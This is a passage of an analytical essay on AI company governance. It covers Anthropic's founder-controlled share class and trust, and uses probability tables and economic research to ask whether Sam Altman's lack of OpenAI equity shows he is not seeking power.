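Mowshowitz also criticizes the trust for looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". According to Lichtenberg, its four current members are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. A fifth seat is empty. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, yet none of the four built his reputation in that field. They are well qualified to notice mismanagement or a conflict of interest, but it is less clear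 that they could tell, without relying on Anthropic's staff, that a model was too dangerous to release.

### Shielding the company from its shareholders

The Information reported that the purpose of Class F was to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. In the S-1, Anthropic says it believes the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Suppose Anthropic's board delays a profitable model for six months because it fails a safety test, and the share price falls by a third. At an ordinary company, an investment fund could buy shares cheaply, persuade other investors that the delay was a mistake and nominate its own directors. At Anthropic, the fund would lose unless most of the founders agreed with it. The directors' duty to Anthropic's public purpose does little good if they can lose their seats for taking it seriously. This is a good argument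 for the founders' control at a company whose products could be catastrophic.

A founder who gives away 80% of his shares under the pledge keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar they are worth, so he has less to gain personally from rushing a release. But he still cares about the share price, because the other 80 cents will go to causes he has chosen. If he believes that philanthropy saves millions of lives, he could feel strongly about having another $10 billion to give, and he may be as eager for revenue as a founder who wants the money for himself.

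Anthropic also faces market pressure that doesn't come from shareholders' votes. It has committed to spending about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including about $70 billion within a year, and it can't pay for that without very large revenues. Zinner points out that its suppliers have contractual rights beyond those their shares give them, for instance over what happens if Anthropic fails to pay its rent, though he has no evidence that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve itself. Class F protects the founders from investors who want them to go faster, but it doesn't reduce the pressure from competitors or from the founders' own wish to win.

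### Giving up wealth and keeping control

The objection to the design is that the founders are giving away money, which they can most easily spare, while keeping control. After donating 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% of Anthropic but still have more than half of the general vote. If they made a decision that cost shareholders $100 billion, they would bear about $2 billion of the loss. Class A holders could not stop them. Anthropic warns in the filing that those holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

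As with Musk's plans for Tesla, shareholders have to trust that the people in control will keep their good intentions and good judgment, although Anthropic's arrangement better protects against one person losing either.

The donations could even add to the founders' influence. A founder who gives through his own foundation decides who gets the grants, and whoever directs $79 billion will matter a great deal to universities, charities and research groups, including some that study AI policy or criticise AI companies. The founders should still give the money away, because it could do enormous good, but the pledge should not be treated as giving up power.

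Amodei had called for both gifts in January. By December, as far as outsiders could see, the founders had given up little of their wealth, and they had gained voting control that they did not have when he wrote the essay. However, other people choose most of the company's directors, a limit that neither Musk at SpaceX nor Zuckerberg at Meta has accepted. The trust is much better evidence than the pledge that the founders are willing to be overruled. It would be stronger evidence if the trustees had appointed directors whom the founders opposed and the founders had accepted the choice.

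## October 2026: Altman's regret, and research on leaders who forgo pay

Three weeks before Anthropic published its S-1, Altman told Mark Guiducci, global editorial director of Vanity Fair, that holding no OpenAI shares had been a mistake, calling it a "big trust-destroying thing to not have equity". The magazine recorded the interview on 11 September 2026 and published it on 5 October. According to Dina, it disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.

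Altman said the choice was a mistake because most people don't think about the world that way. Money was once a strong motive for him, he said, and he hasn't lost his taste for nice things, but he doesn't want any more "stuff", and he gave this as his reason for wishing he had taken the stock. Someone who wants nothing more has little use for shares, but his reasoning makes sense if he regrets the choice because of what other people think. Shares would have given him a motive the public could recognise, and he would have lost nothing by accepting them.

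### "Closer to true"

Guiducci also asked whether Altman does the job for power. Altman said this "would be closer to true". He then said he does it because it is the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and because he wants to leave a mark.

Dina paraphrases the question, so little should depend on its exact wording. "Closer" most naturally compares power with money, which Altman had just said no longer drives him. On that reading, he said that power explains his choice of job better than money does, then gave the explanation he prefers. Although he did not say that he wants power, he did not answer "no".

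Altman's preferred explanation, a desire for impact, is also hard to separate from a desire for power. A mathematician can have a great impact by proving a theorem, without telling anyone what to do, but the head of OpenAI has an impact mostly by making decisions that other people live with. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether Altman would be just as happy if somebody else ran OpenAI equally well. He has not answered that question in any of these interviews.

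In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman described what being in charge is like. He recalled a debate at OpenAI over whether to release a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older model than the one staff were used to. Most of his colleagues opposed the release because they didn't think the product would be very good. "So finally I just said, 'Let's do it'," he said, and the company released ChatGPT. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI when he made this consequential decision.

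### How the regret developed

Altman had been tired of questions about his equity since at least June 2023, when he joked about taking a single share to end them. In May 2024 he told *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, that he had no equity because of the rule that most directors be disinterested, and that this sometimes led to "weird questions" about his motives, according to a TubeGraph summary. He also said that the device and chip companies he was reportedly involved in would belong to OpenAI, not to him, apparently in response to listeners' suspicions that he was making money elsewhere.

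In the 2025 interview, Altman expressed regret about the whole structure. When the interviewer asked whether the nonprofit had become a millstone around the company's neck, he said that "of course" they would have set things up differently if they had known what they know now. He explained that they had chosen a nonprofit because they expected to be a research lab, with no product and no plan for revenue. That is a much more practical reason than the one OpenAI gave in 2015, that freedom from financial obligations would help it focus on benefiting humanity. The two reasons are compatible, but only the 2015 reason would lead anyone to trust the founders more.

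Stratechery also asked Altman for his personal reason for starting OpenAI. He said that building AGI and making it a force for good would be one of the most "exciting, interesting, impactful, positive" things anybody could do. Later he said that he had wanted "to get to run an AGI research lab" and had not expected to run a big consumer internet company.

Altman has described his motives fairly consistently. In 2023, 2025 and 2026 he named interest and impact, and he has never claimed to be selfless. But his view of his lack of equity changed. He used to mention it willingly, and Fortune noted in 2024 that he had repeatedly drawn public attention to it. By 2026 he thought it was making people trust him less.

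### How much should declining equity change anyone's mind?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people lead AI companies, that half of them seek power, and that all of them are offered equity. If 30% of the power-seekers and 60% of the others decline it, then 90 leaders decline, and 30 of them are power-seekers. Learning that a leader declined therefore lowers the chance that he seeks power from 50% to 33%, which is useful reassurance.

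Now suppose that 50% of the power-seekers would decline. Then 50 of them and 60 others have no shares. The chance that someone without shares is a power-seeker is 50 out of 110, or 45%, so we learn almost nothing from the fact that they declined.

| Power-seekers who decline | Others who decline | Chance that a leader who declined seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% |
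| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% |

Only the ratio between the first two columns matters. If power-seekers forgo pay as often as everyone else, forgoing it doesn't show whether a leader seeks power, however rare or admirable the choice is. In the last row, power-seekers forgo pay more often than others, which makes it a mild warning sign.

The starting estimate of a 50% chance that a leader seeks power may be too low for people who have fought their way to the top of a large company. If 80% of such leaders seek power, the first row's figures would lower that estimate only to 67%.

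The example also assumes that each leader turned down a real offer, and no such offer to Altman is known. Still, he could probably have had some shares if he had pressed for them.

Nobody has measured how often power-hungry executives decline equity, so the true ratio is unknown. Research on three related topics gives some idea of what it might be.

### Chief executives paid one dollar

Some chief executives of listed companies take a salary of one dollar a year, and the press often praises them for it. Gilberto Loureiro, Anil Makhija and Dan Zhang studied 50 of these executives in *The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary* (2011) and found that they largely made up for the lost salary with less visible pay in shares and options. The executives also tended to be richer than their peers, to own more of their companies and to have more influence over them. Shareholders did not do better afterwards.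 The researchers concluded that the gesture was mostly opportunistic.

The main finding does not apply to Altman. The one-dollar executives gave up the small, visible part of their pay and kept the large part, whereas Altman has a small salary and no shares or options in OpenAI. The finding fits Musk better, since he has a small salary and an enormous stake at SpaceX. Altman could make an equivalent swap only if his outside holdings replaced the pay he gave up, but some of those holdings predate any deal with OpenAI.

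The finding about which executives forgo pay is more relevant. If rich and influential executives are the most likely to forgo a salary, then doing so is not a sign of modest ambitions. But an executive can have influence without craving it, and he may need to be rich before he can go without a salary. The sample was also small, at fifty people, and all of them answered to ordinary shareholders.

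### What buyers pay for control

Economists have a way to measure what control of a company is worth apart from a share of the profits. In *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales looked at sales of controlling blocks, which are stakes large enough for the buyer to run the company. They compared the price per share the buyer paid with the market price just after the announcement. That market price reflects how investors expect the company to do under its new owner, so anything extra the buyer paid must be for something ordinary shareholders don't get.

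Larkspur, the invented company, has 1,000 shares worth $10,000 each. If a buyer pays $12,000 a share for a block of 600 and the other shares keep trading at $10,000, the buyer has paid an extra $2,000 a share, or $1.2 million in total. That is 12% of Larkspur's $10 million value, so Dyck and Zingales would record the value of control as 12%.

They did this for 393 deals in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. On average, control was worth 14% of the value of a company's equity. The country averages ranged from −4% in Japan, where buyers paid less than the market price, to 65% in Brazil. The average in the United States was about 1%.

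This is good evidence that people benefit from running companies in ways beyond their share of the profits, and that they will sometimes pay a great deal for those benefits. A person who gets no profit from a company can therefore still gain from controlling it.

However, much of that gain is probably money. Someone who controls a company can have it buy from another firm he owns, or sell him its assets cheaply. Dyck and Zingales found that control was worth less in countries with good legal protection for small shareholders, high newspaper circulation and high tax compliance. This is consistent with buyers paying for the chance to take money out of the company, because laws and newspapers would do less to reduce the pleasure of being in charge.

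Even at the low American figure of 1%, control of a company valued at $852 billion would be worth $8.5 billion, about twice Forbes's estimate of Altman's fortune. That figure may be too low for OpenAI, because it comes from sales of ordinary companies in the 1990s, and none of those buyers thought they were acquiring the firm that would build AGI. Altman also has no block of shares to sell, so there will never be a market price for what his position is worth to him.

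### Do people trust a speaker with nothing to gain?

Psychologists have tested how audiences respond to people who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument for giving courts either more power or less, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

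The criminal's interest was in avoiding punishment rather than money, but the same reasoning applies. Listeners consider why someone is telling them something. If the speaker stands to lose by it, they can rule out the most obvious selfish reason and are more inclined to think he means it.

This helps to explain why a claim of financial disinterest is worth making. The experiment measured only how readers reacted, so it doesn't show that the claim deserves the trust it wins. The readers couldn't tell whether the criminal was sincere, and people who hear a chief executive say that he owns no shares can't tell whether he is either.

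Altman's experience looks like the opposite of this result, since he says that having no equity destroyed trust. One difference is that the criminal was plainly arguing against his interests, because everyone knows why a criminal would prefer weaker courts. Altman was not arguing against his interests when he told people he had no shares. Many of them couldn't see what he was getting out of the job, so they started to look for a hidden motive.

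### In defence of the inference

Going without shares in OpenAI has cost Altman a lot of money. At the 2026 valuation, a 1% stake, less than a third the size of Brockman's, would have tripled his fortune. People who care mainly about money don't usually pass that up. He could not have known in 2019 what the shares would be worth, and he deserves credit only for what he could foresee. But he continued to go without as the company's value rose for years, and he took nothing at the recapitalisation in October 2025, when he knew what a stake was worth.

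Having no shares also removes a motive for recklessness. Suppose releasing a model before the safety tests are finished would add $50 billion to OpenAI's value. A chief executive with 7% of the company would gain $3.5 billion, while Altman would gain nothing directly. When Guiducci asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets after going public and the share price fell, Altman answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He said that OpenAI would put its mission first and was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. This is much easier to believe from someone who would not lose billions of dollars himself, although OpenAI's staff and investors would, and they helped decide who ran the company in 2023.

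A chief executive without shares can also help decide payouts, share sales and the price of a takeover without the board worrying that he is setting the value of his own stake. Fortune said in a summer 2025 headline that Altman's net worth "won't jolt" as OpenAI grows, because he has no equity. That is right about OpenAI's own shares, but its contracts with companies he partly owns could still affect his net worth.

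These are good arguments that greed is less likely to distort Altman's decisions, which matters whatever else he wants. They apply to power only if people who seek power usually want money as well. That is probably true of many of them, since money buys influence and some people want everything. If it is true of most, declining equity is real evidence that Altman isn't seeking power, somewhere near the first row of the table.

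### Against it

The sacrifice was much smaller for Altman than it would be for most people, so it is weak evidence that he is indifferent to money. Economists often make the simplifying assumption that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their satisfaction. On that assumption, another $10 billion is worth almost 17 doublings to someone with $100,000, but fewer than two to someone with $4 billion. Altman says there is nothing more he wants to buy, so the money may be worth even less than that to him.

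People who want influence above all may also find it easier to give up money. Paul Graham allowed for this when he suggested that Altman "likes power". If that is a common reason for forgoing pay, the last row of the table is the right one. Nobody knows whether it is common, but Musk's campaign for votes at Tesla shows that such people exist.

Another problem is that claiming to be disinterested can bring influence. Senators and journalists listen more favorably to a leader they regard as disinterested when he proposes rules for his own industry. Leaders who know this and want influence have an extra reason to decline shares, which raises their number in the first column and makes the signal less informative. Altman's complaint that the choice destroyed trust is some evidence that he didn't make it for this purpose, though it may have been a strategy that stopped working.

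Interviews provide more direct evidence about Altman's wish for power. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for the *New Yorker*, most of whom described him as having an unrelenting drive for more power, according to Mother Jones (2026). One board member said that he combined a strong desire to be liked with an almost "sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former board member, was kinder, saying that he was no "Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of the changing claims he made in his sales pitches.

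If most of 100 people who know a chief executive say that he wants power, that should count for more than the fact that he owns no shares, because their accounts are directly about whether he wants power. They should count for more even though people who agree to talk to investigative reporters are not a random sample, former colleagues often have grievances, and many of them could mistake ordinary ambition for a desire for power.

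Altman's own statements suggest the opposite. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra he feared AI would end up under the control of a few companies or people, and that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". He also warned against people so frightened of AI that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety, which SiliconANGLE took as a dig at Amodei. He plans to eventually hand management of OpenAI to an AI, according to Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026), a summary of a podcast about Forbes's profile of him.

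He may mean all of this. But a leader doesn't have to give anything up to say that power should be widely shared, and a plan to step aside at some unspecified time requires no sacrifice until that time comes. A power-seeker could say the same things just as easily, so these statements belong in the third row of the table.

An act would be more revealing if it were easy to accept for people who don't want power and hard for those who do. For example, a leader might give outsiders a right to dismiss him that neither his staff nor his investors could undo. Suppose, again with invented numbers and even odds, that 40% of leaders who don't seek power would accept this but only 10% of those who do. A leader who accepted it would then have a 20% chance of being a power-seeker, even if he kept all his shares, compared with 33% for one who declined equity, on the most favourable figures above.
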